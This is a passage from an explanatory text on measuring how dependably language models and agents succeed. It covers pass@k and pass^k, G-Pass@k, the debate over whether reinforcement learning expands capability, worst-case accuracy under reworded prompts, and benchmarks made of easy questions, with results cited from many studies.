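In the experiments so far, repeated trials mostly show agents succeeding on some attempts at a task and failing on others. *DMAIC-Bench*, however, contains a kind of decision that nearly every agent gets wrong nearly every time. Its 97 tasks are industrial quality projects in which an early check determines whether the next analysis is valid. For example, an agent studying measurements from a factory process can use a control chart, which plots the measurements over time, to check whether the process is stable. If it is not, a standard index of how well the process keeps within its limits is not valid, and the agent should do a different analysis, such as looking for the cause of the instability.

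In 18 of the tasks, the evidence calls for such a change of route. Thirteen agents attempted each of these tasks three times. In their 234 first attempts, they followed the right route to the end only six times and calculated the invalid index anyway 216 times. Eleven agents had a pass^3 of zero on these tasks, and the best agent solved two of the 18 on all three attempts. Ten of the thirteen agents solved none of the 18 on the first attempt, so occasional failures are unlikely to explain their pass^3 of zero.

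Retries and majority votes would rarely correct such a mistake. The agents often had the information they needed. Across all failed checks, *DMAIC-Bench* counts 174 errors in which the agent correctly calculated and reported the failing result, then ran the analysis that the result ruled out.

The scoring somewhat overstates the harm these failures would cause. An attempt fails if the agent runs a forbidden calculation, even if the agent doesn't use the result in its final report. Quality-control experts read the reports from 32 such failures. In 17, the agent drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action that the evidence ruled out. In the other 15, it left out the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted, so a manager who saw only the report would not have been harmed.

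The wording of the task also mattered. Adding a note that stopping for a good reason counted as finishing the job raised GPT-6 Astra's share of correct decisions after a failed check from 23% to 79%. But Astra also began to stop or change course when it should have continued, and its accuracy at those points fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's share of correct decisions after failed checks stayed at 23% with the note. Three attempts under the original wording would have shown the same consistent failure in both agents, but not that the added instruction could change only Astra's behavior.

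## Many attempts at one mathematics or programming problem

The agent experiments described so far used at most 20 trials per task. A short mathematics problem takes far less computing to attempt, so researchers can run a model on it thousands of times and estimate the success probability p precisely. After 10,000 independent attempts, the observed success rate typically differs from p by half a percentage point or less.

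### Ten thousand attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They used 128 school word problems from the GSM8K set, 128 harder problems from the MATH set, 130 problems that require a proof in Lean (a language in which a computer can check proofs), and a set of competitive programming problems. Two versions of Llama 3, an openly available model, made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. A DeepSeek coding model made 250 attempts at fixing each of a set of real software faults.

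The share of problems solved at least once (pass@k) kept rising over the whole range of attempts tested. On the software faults, it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems on an average attempt and 57% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Since pass^k can't exceed average accuracy, its pass^k is at most 0.27% for any k.

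Most of the gain from extra attempts was useful only to someone who could tell which answers were correct. The smaller Llama model solved 82.9% of the MATH problems at least once in 100 attempts and 98.4% at least once in 10,000. The researchers also tried choosing one answer per problem without the answer key, by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. The method that improved most between 100 and 10,000 attempts went from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems correct.

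The experiment also measured the distribution of p across problems. On the 128 school problems, the smaller Llama model had a success rate above 75% on 84, between 25% and 75% on 29, between 10% and 25% on ten, and below 10% on five. One of those five had a wrong answer key. It was also the only school problem for which the larger Llama model never gave the "correct" answer in 10,000 attempts, so heavy sampling can expose faulty problems. Brown and colleagues also found less obvious faults in the software tasks, 11.3% of which had tests that could pass or fail the same code on different runs.

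### Why the average improves slowly

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed a puzzle in these results. On a single problem, the chance of no success in k attempts, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, so if p is 0.5 it halves with every attempt. But averaged over many problems, the failures usually fell much more slowly. Brown and colleagues had found that the curves roughly follow

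−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants for a given model and test. Once most problems have been solved, the left side is close to the share still unsolved. This is a power law, in which doubling the number of attempts always reduces the quantity by the same factor.

The average failure rate falls as a power law because problems differ in difficulty. If p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of attempts. Half the problems are then unsolved after one attempt, 9% after ten and 1% after 99. The easy problems are solved early, and those that remain have increasingly small p. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems and found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem but as a power law on average.

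They also proved which distributions have this effect. If the density of problems near p = 0 is about C × p^(b−1), then for large k

share of problems still unsolved ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for a given b. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the average implies this pattern near zero. A smaller b means that more problems are crowded close to zero and that extra attempts help less.

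Success also rises slowly with more attempts on *CAM-Bench* (2026), a newer test of applied mathematics in Lean. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 5.8% of the problems with one attempt and 19.7% with 32. If every problem had been equally hard, 32 independent attempts would have solved 85%. The comparison is approximate because the paper also uses the name pass@32 for a procedure in which the model repairs one proof over 32 turns, which are not fresh attempts.

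### The other end of the scale

The same mathematics applies to pass^k with success and failure swapped. As k grows, p^k falls exponentially on each problem, but its average across problems can fall much more slowly. If no problem has a p of exactly 1 and the density of problems near p = 1 is about C × (1 − p)^(b−1), pass^k is about C × Γ(b) × k^(−b) for large k.

Pass@k and pass^k therefore depend on opposite ends of the distribution.

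| p on one problem | At least one success in 100 attempts | 100 successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 100% | 90% |

Raising p, the chance of solving a problem on one attempt, from 0.99 to 0.999 has no visible effect on pass@100 but more than doubles the chance that all 100 attempts succeed. Even a long pass@k curve therefore can't show how dependable a model is on the problems it usually solves. The published groups for the school problems can't show this either, because the top group covers success rates from 75% to 100%. A model has a 10% chance of solving a problem at the bottom of that group eight times in a row, but a 99% chance for a problem with p = 0.999.

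Very low success rates are hard to measure with small samples. If a model never solves a problem in n attempts, its probability of success p might be zero or just below 1/n. To predict pass@k, Schaeffer and colleagues count the problems in this uncertain range and fit a distribution that puts the same share of problems there. On artificial data with a known answer, this gave about a tenth of the error of fitting the pass@k curve directly. The same approach might work for pass^k, where the uncertain problems are those the model solved on every attempt, but the prediction would depend on the assumed shape of the distribution near 1.

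### Asking for most attempts to succeed

Requiring every attempt to succeed is strict, and for some uses a large majority is enough. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, introduced G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a set share τ of k attempts succeed. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a problem, the estimate for that problem is

G-Pass@k(τ) = the sum of C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), for j from ⌈τk⌉ to c

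C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k attempts from n, and ⌈τk⌉ is τ × k rounded up. Each term is the share of sets of k attempts with exactly j successes, which statisticians call a hypergeometric probability. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

With six successes in eight attempts and k = 4, for example, there are 70 possible sets of four attempts. Fifteen contain four successes, 40 contain three and 15 contain two. The estimate is therefore 21% for τ = 1, 79% for τ = 0.75 and 100% for τ = 0.5. At τ = 1, only the sets without a failure count, so the formula becomes the usual estimate of pass^k. When τ is so small that ⌈τk⌉ = 1, one success is enough, so the formula becomes the estimate of pass@k.

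Liu and colleagues sampled 48 answers to each problem in LiveMathBench, a set of competition and exam problems in English and Chinese, and calculated the scores for k = 16.

| Model | Accuracy, one fixed answer | At least 8 of 16 correct | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.0% | 18.2% | 11.3% | 4.5% |
| Mistral Large | 41.6% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.7% | 47.3% | 39.6% | 29.0% |
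| QwQ-32B-Preview | 72.7% | 74.9% | 65.8% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.1% | 83.6% | 79.1% | 69.5% |

The accuracy column is based on one answer per problem, for which the model always takes the most probable token, not on an average over the samples, so part of each drop could come from the change in how the model chose its tokens. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a harder American competition, the score of OpenAI's o1-mini fell from an average accuracy of 60.3% to 15.6% when all 16 answers had to be correct. These models are well over a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

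The choice of the threshold τ can change which model looks more dependable. Liu and colleagues consider Mistral Large less stable than Qwen2.5-72B, and on their summary score, which averages results over thresholds above one half, Qwen scores 37.8% and Mistral 36.4%. But Mistral leads by almost four points when all 16 answers must be correct. A user who can take a majority vote should prefer Qwen, while one who acts on every answer without checking might prefer Mistral for problems like those it gets right all 16 times.

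Two models or two tests can also have nearly the same pass@k and very different consistency. QwQ solved 92.3% of the problems from a Chinese college entrance examination at least once in 16 attempts, and 88.4% of those from a university competition. It solved 55.0% of the examination problems all 16 times, but only 11.7% of the competition problems. (The competition accuracies are all multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests a set of about 11 problems.)

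In another experiment, the researchers deliberately mixed test problems into a model's training data. Without these problems, the model's accuracy on a single fixed answer was 5 points above its score for all 16 answers. When the test problems were repeated six to 16 times in training, the gap was 18 to 26 points. Leaked test problems can therefore inflate average accuracy without a matching gain in consistent success.

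### What reinforcement learning changes

Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a training problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Average accuracy usually rises, but researchers disagree about whether the trained model can solve problems that the original "base" model couldn't, or only solves more often the problems that the base model already solved sometimes.

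Average accuracy can't settle this. Suppose a base model has a 50% chance of solving each of 60% of the problems on any attempt, and no chance of solving the rest. Two kinds of training could each double its average accuracy from 30% to 60%.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 60% | 0.2% |
| p rises to 1 on the problems it sometimes solved | 60% | 60% | 60% |
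| p becomes 0.6 on every problem | 60% | 100% | 1.7% |

The first kind of training produces a model that is fully dependable on a known part of the test, and the second produces one that can solve any problem on the test but none of them dependably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared pass@k curves for models before and after training, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

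On Minerva, one trained model had more problems with a success rate p near 1 and fewer with p around 0.1 or 0.2, but it also had more problems that it never solved. This shift should raise pass^k, which depends on the problems with p near 1, but it lowers pass@k for large k. Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base models were just guessing final answers by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems each model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25.

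*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reaches a similar result by examining 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model already solved these problems in 23.5% of sampled attempts, and it solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. The paper acknowledges that longer training can add modest new ability.

The training procedure itself helps to explain the pattern. A common version, called GRPO, gives each answer in a group a score:

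advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards + a small constant)

The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every answer is wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the reason ordinary training rarely enables a model to solve new problems. The model also learns nothing when every answer is right, because the advantages are again zero. With eight answers per group, all eight are right 92% of the time at p = 0.99, and all eight are wrong 92% of the time at p = 0.01. Training therefore becomes less effective as p approaches 1, where further gains still matter a great deal for pass^k.

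In each of three rounds of training, Cai and colleagues added up to 20 worked solutions from a teacher for problems at the edge of what the model could solve. Average pass@256 across three mathematics tests rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that the limit on what a model can solve can be raised, but not by reinforcement learning alone, because the worked solutions were outside help. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@k curve. The benefit of such help doesn't always last. Le and colleagues found that a small model trained with hints from the solutions had a 27% lower pass@8 on its training problems when the hints were missing.

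The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve new problems comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). A small Qwen model had a pass@128 of zero on one family of artificial tasks, but solved the whole family after reinforcement learning in stages. However, this was a favourable case, because the model trained on 742 tasks of exactly the kind it was tested on. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) uses varied mathematics problems that base models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, and reports only "modest expansion" from current reinforcement learning methods. It attributes this mainly to training's failure to discover effective solutions, citing the better results of models that learned from a stronger teacher.

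No finite number of attempts can show that a base model would never solve a problem. As Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability would eventually solve every problem. After 128 failures in a row, p could still be as high as 2.3%, by the same 95% bound as before. Both sides are therefore arguing about how far training can raise very small probabilities, and whether it lowers others.

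### The dispute over agents

Agents may differ from models that answer in one go, because agents can gather information between steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of tool use. A question such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" needs two searches, because the agent must find the director's name before it can look up the nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, making more attempts doesn't provide the second search.

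The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 search questions and tested it on 100 new questions of each kind, with 64 attempts per question. On questions that needed two searches in sequence, reinforcement learning lowered pass@1 slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%, which on its own would suggest that the training had failed. But the training also raised pass@64 from 77% to 81%. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

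But the four-point gain is weak evidence. It comes from five questions that only the trained agent solved, minus one that only the base agent solved. If each of the six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training didn't include, the two agents also differed on six, and each solved three that the other didn't. A question that the base agent failed 64 times could still have a 4.6% chance of being solved on each attempt, which is too high to call the question beyond the agent's ability.

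The comparison with another training method gives stronger evidence. A third agent learned by imitating expert solutions to the same 200 questions, and its pass@64 on the two-step questions fell to 73%. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitator never solved, and the imitator solved one that the other agent never did. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The imitator also tried about 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 46, which leaves fewer ways for a later attempt to succeed where an earlier one failed.

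Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the agent new capabilities, but their explanation of how it did so is closer to the opposing view. They found that training made the base model's more successful strategies more common and added few new ones. If so, the base agent may already have had a small chance of solving the five newly solved questions. Giving it more attempts at those five would test this directly.

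## Worst-case and consistency scores when the prompt changes

Repeated attempts at a mathematics problem all start from the same text, but people word the same request to an AI system in different ways. A model that always succeeds with one wording may fail with another, so researchers test each task with several wordings. They often use templates, which are fixed texts with a gap for the question and can be reused for every task in the test.

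The results form a grid with a row for each task and a column for each version. Researchers summarise the grid in several ways:

mean accuracy = the share of all cells that are right

spread = the best column's accuracy minus the worst column's

worst-template accuracy = the worst column's accuracy

worst-case accuracy = the share of rows in which every cell is right

consistency rate = the share of rows with the same answer in every cell, right or wrong

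Worst-template accuracy averages over tasks for each template and then takes the lowest average, while worst-case accuracy takes the lowest score for each task and then averages over tasks. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a model is tested with four templates and fails a different 10% of the tasks under each one. Its worst-template accuracy is 90%, but its worst-case accuracy is only 60%, because it fails 40% of the tasks under at least one template. Comparing the template scores would miss this effect of wording, since all four are 90%. The table compares this model with two others that have the same mean accuracy.

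| Failures under four templates | Mean | Spread | Worst-template accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different tenth of tasks under each | 90% | 0 | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| The same tenth, with the same wrong answers | 90% | 0 | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 40% of tasks under one, none under the others | 90% | 40 points | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Worst-case accuracy can't exceed worst-template accuracy, which can't exceed the mean. It also can't fall below 100% minus the sum of the templates' failure rates, which is 60% for all three models. Published scores for separate templates therefore give upper and lower bounds on worst-case accuracy even when nobody has calculated it.

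A company that puts its own template around every request can avoid the one bad template in the last row. When the failures are scattered, choosing a different template doesn't help, because every template has the same average accuracy. If customers write the requests themselves, a customer's chance of a right answer is the mean accuracy over the wordings that customers use, not the worst-case accuracy.

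### Small changes to the question

Researchers were scoring related questions as a group before today's chatbots existed. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts made small edits to questions from ten language tests, usually to change the right answer. One test asks whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. One true sentence described two similar chow dogs face to face in one image. Changing "two" to "three" or the dogs to cats made it false.

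A contrast set is a group of such neighbouring questions, and a model has contrast consistency on the set if it gets all of them right. Models of the time performed up to 25% worse on the edited questions than on the original tests. A model that ignores the edit and repeats its earlier answer fails, whereas a good model should repeat its answer when a question is only paraphrased. Gardner and colleagues also warn that only failures are conclusive, because no expert can write every possible edit and a model that passes may still fail on another one.

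*DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied an all-or-nothing score to mathematics questions with pictures. It used 501 short programs, each generating versions of one question with different numbers, graphs or shapes, and tested models on ten versions of each question. Worst-case accuracy was the share of questions for which a model solved all ten. When the prompt contained no worked examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest mean accuracy, 64.8%, and a worst-case accuracy of 35.3%, while GPT-4o scored 63.7% and 34.7%. If every version of every question had been equally hard for Claude, it would have solved all ten versions of only about 1% of questions, so its failures were concentrated on some of the questions.

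One of the programs draws the graph of |x − a|, a V with its corner at x = a, and asks whether the function is differentiable at x = 0. GPT-4o answered correctly when the corner was at 0. Zou and colleagues tried eight further versions with the corner elsewhere. In seven of them, GPT-4o still placed the corner at 0 and answered incorrectly.

These versions differ in more than wording, and some may be harder, with more awkward numbers or a graph that is more difficult to read. Part of the drop from 65% to 35% may therefore reflect differences in difficulty. Students averaged 77.3% on similar questions, but they saw only two versions of each, so the models' worst-case scores over ten versions can't be compared with a human one. Humanity's First Exam uses questions so easy that a dependable model should never miss one.

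### Rewording the same request

Three 2024 studies changed only the wording of their prompts. The models they tested are long out of date, but each study summarised its results differently, and the choice of summary affects what the results mean.

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write ten paraphrases of each request in a set of everyday chatbot requests. People checked and corrected the paraphrases. Another model then estimated the probability that each answer was better than a reference answer, so a score of 50% means that the two are equally good. For each request, the researchers took the lowest and highest scores across the eleven wordings, including the original, and averaged each over all requests. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2% over all wordings, 9.4% on the worst wording of each request and 54.9% on the best.

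The worst wordings were hard to predict. The three Llama models had the same worst wording on only about 2% of requests. When shown the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would lead it to a better answer, Llama-2-70B-chat chose correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Combining the wordings helped. At each token, the software averaged the model's probabilities over all eleven wordings to produce a single answer. This answer scored 31.4% for Llama-2-70B-chat, slightly above the model's average for separate wordings and far above its worst. For the 13-billion-parameter version, however, the combined answer scored 17.3%, below the average of 24.0%. The method also multiplies the computation required.

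Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied instruction templates instead, and on a larger scale. They collected about 5,000 templates for 39 tasks and tested 20 models on them, producing some 6.5 million answers. Tiny edits could have large effects. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 81% when told to create a "word" that excludes a given letter, but 42% when "word" was replaced with "term". (These percentages are consistent with a 26-question test, one question per letter, on which the model got 21 right and then 11.) The effects also differed between models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's average by 28 points and raised a larger one's by 46.

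The models' rankings also changed. On one reasoning task, the model T0pp ranked first of eleven with one template and ninth with another. This was the most extreme of about 15,000 possible pairs among roughly 175 templates, so it exaggerates the usual disagreement. Over all templates, agreement between the rankings ranged from 0.63 to 0.87 on the 15 tasks of this kind, where 1 means identical rankings. On ten simple word tasks, it was only 0.27 to 0.54.

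Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the choice of score should depend on how it will be used. A developer building one product can search for the best template, so the maximum over templates is relevant. For comparing models in general, they recommend the mean. The two scores can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B reached 74% with its best template but averaged 17% across templates.

Running every question under every template is expensive, and Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, found a way to run only a small sample of the combinations. Their method, PromptEval, assumes that

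probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ measures how well the template works and β how hard the question is. After fitting these numbers to the sample, the method estimates each template's accuracy from the answers it has and the predicted probabilities for the rest. Sorting the estimates gives quantiles. The 5% quantile, for instance, is the score that only one template in twenty falls below, which the researchers suggest as a measure of what an inexperienced user might get. For 100 templates on MMLU, a test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, PromptEval estimated the quantiles accurately for the cost of running two templates in full. The extreme quantiles, which matter most to a cautious buyer, generally need a larger sample than the median.

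PromptEval estimates the accuracy of whole templates, so its low quantiles resemble worst-template accuracy rather than worst-case accuracy. Its formula can represent a template that is better or worse for every question, but not one that helps on some questions and hurts on others. For the model that fails on a different tenth of tasks under each of four templates, it could correctly estimate 90% accuracy for every template without showing that the model succeeds under all four on only 60% of tasks. Polo and colleagues found signs on MMLU that such gains and losses cancel out. A model's average over all subjects varied relatively little between templates, while the spread within a single subject was typically around 10 points.

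### When the marking is too strict

A changed template can change the form of an answer without changing its content. If the marking software expects "B" and the model writes out the text of option B, the software may record a failure. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from such marking. They ran seven models on six tests with 12 templates each, always taking the most probable token. They compared traditional scoring, which used fixed rules or the probability that the model assigned to each option, with scoring by a second language model, which judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one.

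Under the traditional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judging model, the standard deviation was half a point. The four openly available models also kept nearly the same order across templates with the judging model, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.30 under the traditional scoring. On the MATH test, where the rule-based marking already recognised equivalent formulas, the two methods agreed and scores varied little under either.

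These results weaken the older evidence. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on two of their three groups of tasks, a rule they call somewhat strict. Some of the score swings they measured on those tasks may have come from marking correct answers wrong because of their form.

But a model's average can stay steady across templates even if it gets different questions wrong under different templates. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates, which removes most of the doubt about the marking. The next table shows the share of questions that received the same verdict, right or wrong, under every template.

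| Test | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | Gemma-2 | 52% |

Overall, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template on 73% of the 300 questions. On the other 80, the result depended on the template. The researchers present the 73% as evidence that templates matter little, which is true for the average score. But the template can still matter to someone who needs the answer to one particular question. On ARC-Challenge, 14% of the sampled questions changed between right and wrong, even though Gemma-2's accuracy stayed close to 90%.

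A judging model can also be too forgiving for some purposes. If a company's software reads only a letter from A to D, an answer in any other form fails, even if it looks sensible to a person. The company's test should parse answers as strictly as its software does.

### Results for newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, altered the questions of existing tests in ways that should not affect the answer. It introduced typos and stray spaces, padded the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, added a persona or an emotional phrase, or had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. People and a judging model found that 99.8% of the cases they judged kept all the information needed. The table shows how many points four of the eight models lost between the clean version and the worst version for each kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice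 tests.

| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Changes to words hurt every model, and the two commercial models did not clearly cope better than the open ones. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrase may even make a question easier by standardising the language, so real customers' wordings could cause more trouble than these figures indicate. GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning, although step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, reducing its average loss on three kinds of word change from 2.8 points to 2.4. Both commercial models now have successors.

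The figures in the table are losses on whole tests, so they compare mean accuracy with worst-template accuracy. To look at single questions, the researchers split the variance of the results into two parts. If q is the share of versions of a question that a model gets right, then

total variance = variance of q across questions + average of q(1 − q)

The second term is zero if every question gets the same verdict in all its versions. Its share of the total, called brittleness, was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

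Brittleness is easy to misread because it is a share of the variance, not a failure rate. A model that gets 99% of the versions of every question right has a brittleness of 100%, because its questions don't differ in difficulty. Most users would prefer this model to one that always solves half the questions and never solves the others, even though the second model has a brittleness of zero.

How much a prompt change matters depends on the test and the change. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes runs of eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% under three sets of instructions, which ranged from none to an expert persona and a constrained format. The three failure rates add up to 4.0%, so GPT-5's worst-case accuracy over these instructions must be between 96.0% and 98.6%. With so few failures, worst-case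 accuracy can't fall far below the average. The questions kept their original wording, though.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a case at the other extreme with a newer model, GPT-5.4, which had to say whether contract clauses amount to a promise not to sue. When the prompt included worked examples, it got 83 of 154 clauses right, or 54%. When the prompt contained only the rule, the clause and the question, it got 143 right, or 93%. On the full set of 308 clauses, it answered "yes" 304 times when given the examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on the same task, so the examples did not mislead every model. Strict marking can't explain the gap, because GPT-5.4's "yes" answers were easy to read and often wrong.

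### More versions, lower scores

Adding a prompt version to a test can lower worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. In the example where a model fails on a different tenth of the tasks with each of four templates, the same model's worst-case accuracy is 90% with one template, 80% with two, 70% with three and 60% with four.

Cao and colleagues measured this effect for Llama-2-70B-chat by averaging the lowest score over every possible selection of a given number of wordings.

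| Wordings per request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the lowest score | 29.2% | 21.0% | 17.5% | 14.0% | 11.2% | 9.4% |

The score was still falling at the end of the curve, although the curve had flattened enough for them to consider ten paraphrases sufficient. Going from five wordings to ten cut the score by more than a quarter. The 9.4% is therefore the result for eleven wordings, and adding more could lower it further.

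Worst-case scores from tests with different numbers of prompt versions can't be compared directly, but an evaluator with the full results can calculate the larger test's expected score with the smaller number of versions. The counting formula for pass^k works here, with versions in place of trials. If a model answers a question correctly under 10 of 12 templates, the probability that it is correct under all five templates in a random selection is C(10, 5)/C(12, 5), or 32%. The question therefore counts as 0.32 when the result is compared with a five-template test, although it counts as zero in worst-case accuracy over all 12.

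The correction assumes that both tests draw their versions from similar sources. Five versions full of typos may be harder than 12 careful paraphrases. Like the minimum, the spread and the consistency rate depend on the number of templates, since a larger collection is more likely to include an unusually good or bad one. The mean and the standard deviation don't systematically rise or fall as templates are added. Hua and colleagues found about as much variation on ARC-Challenge with more than 100 templates as with 12, but adding templates could only have lowered the share of questions with a unanimous verdict or left it unchanged.

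### Wording or chance

A model can also fail on one version of a task by chance. Suppose it answers every question correctly with probability 0.95, whatever the wording. If an evaluator tries ten wordings of each question once each, the model's expected worst-case accuracy is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Ten trials with a single wording would give the same expected score, called pass^10, so a drop in accuracy is evidence that wording matters only if it is larger than repetition alone would produce.

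Few of these studies allow that comparison. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and acknowledge that their measure of prompt sensitivity is an upper bound because it includes random variation. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0, which reduces random variation but doesn't always remove it.

As a control, Zou and colleagues asked models the same question five times at temperature 0, and 94.1% of GPT-4o's answers matched its first one. They conclude that chance can't account for the much lower worst-case accuracy. But a change in 6% of answers adds up over ten versions. If all of this instability fell evenly on the questions GPT-4o could otherwise solve, chance alone would lower its worst-case accuracy to roughly 40%, not far above the measured 34.7%. Their count of consistent failures is stronger evidence. On 21.8% of the 501 questions, GPT-4o could solve some versions but got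 another wrong on every one of five or ten repetitions. Chance is unlikely to explain those failures, though it may explain many of the others.

Even when an evaluator runs each version of a prompt several times, picking out the lowest score can mistake bad luck for a real weakness. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success under each of ten wordings, and the evaluator runs five trials of each. The lowest of the ten observed success rates will average about 51%, so at least one wording will usually look much worse than it is. Running enough new trials with that wording would show that it is no worse than the others.

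Even a few repetitions can separate the two explanations on a single task. Suppose one model succeeds with probability 0.8 under each of five wordings, and a second always succeeds under four of them and always fails under the fifth. With one trial per wording, the first model has a 41% chance of producing four successes and one failure, which is the result the second model always produces. With three trials per wording, the first model has less than a 0.3% chance of failing every trial of one wording and passing all the others, as the second model would. The difference also matters to users, because someone who gets a wrong answer from the first model can ask the same question again, while with the second they have to rephrase it.

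## Easy questions that a dependable model should never miss

A model that fails a hard mathematics problem may be unable to solve it, or may usually solve it but have failed this time. With an easy question, the first explanation is less likely. Any leading model can divide 4,422 by 6, so one that gets this wrong in a school word problem probably has the ability but doesn't apply it dependably. Some researchers have therefore built tests entirely from easy questions, on which a dependable model should score 100%. Such tests need an almost faultless answer key, because a few bad questions can outnumber a good model's own mistakes. Expecting a perfect score also assumes that models can do whatever people find easy, which is doubtful for questions about pictures.

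### What a score of 95% leaves open

By early 2025, leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, the set of school word problems that Brown and colleagues also used. Some developers had stopped reporting the score, and many people in the field assumed that the remaining errors were faults in the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked that assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*

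A model's score alone can't show whether it misses sound questions. Suppose a share f of a test's questions have faulty answer keys, and a model scores s. If the model's answers match the key on every faulty question, its accuracy on the sound questions is (s − f)/(1 − f). If they match on none, it is s/(1 − f). With s = 95% and f = 5%, these are 94.7% and 100%, so the model could miss one sound question in 19 or none at all. Running more trials doesn't help, because the faulty keys also limit a perfect model's pass^k to 95%.

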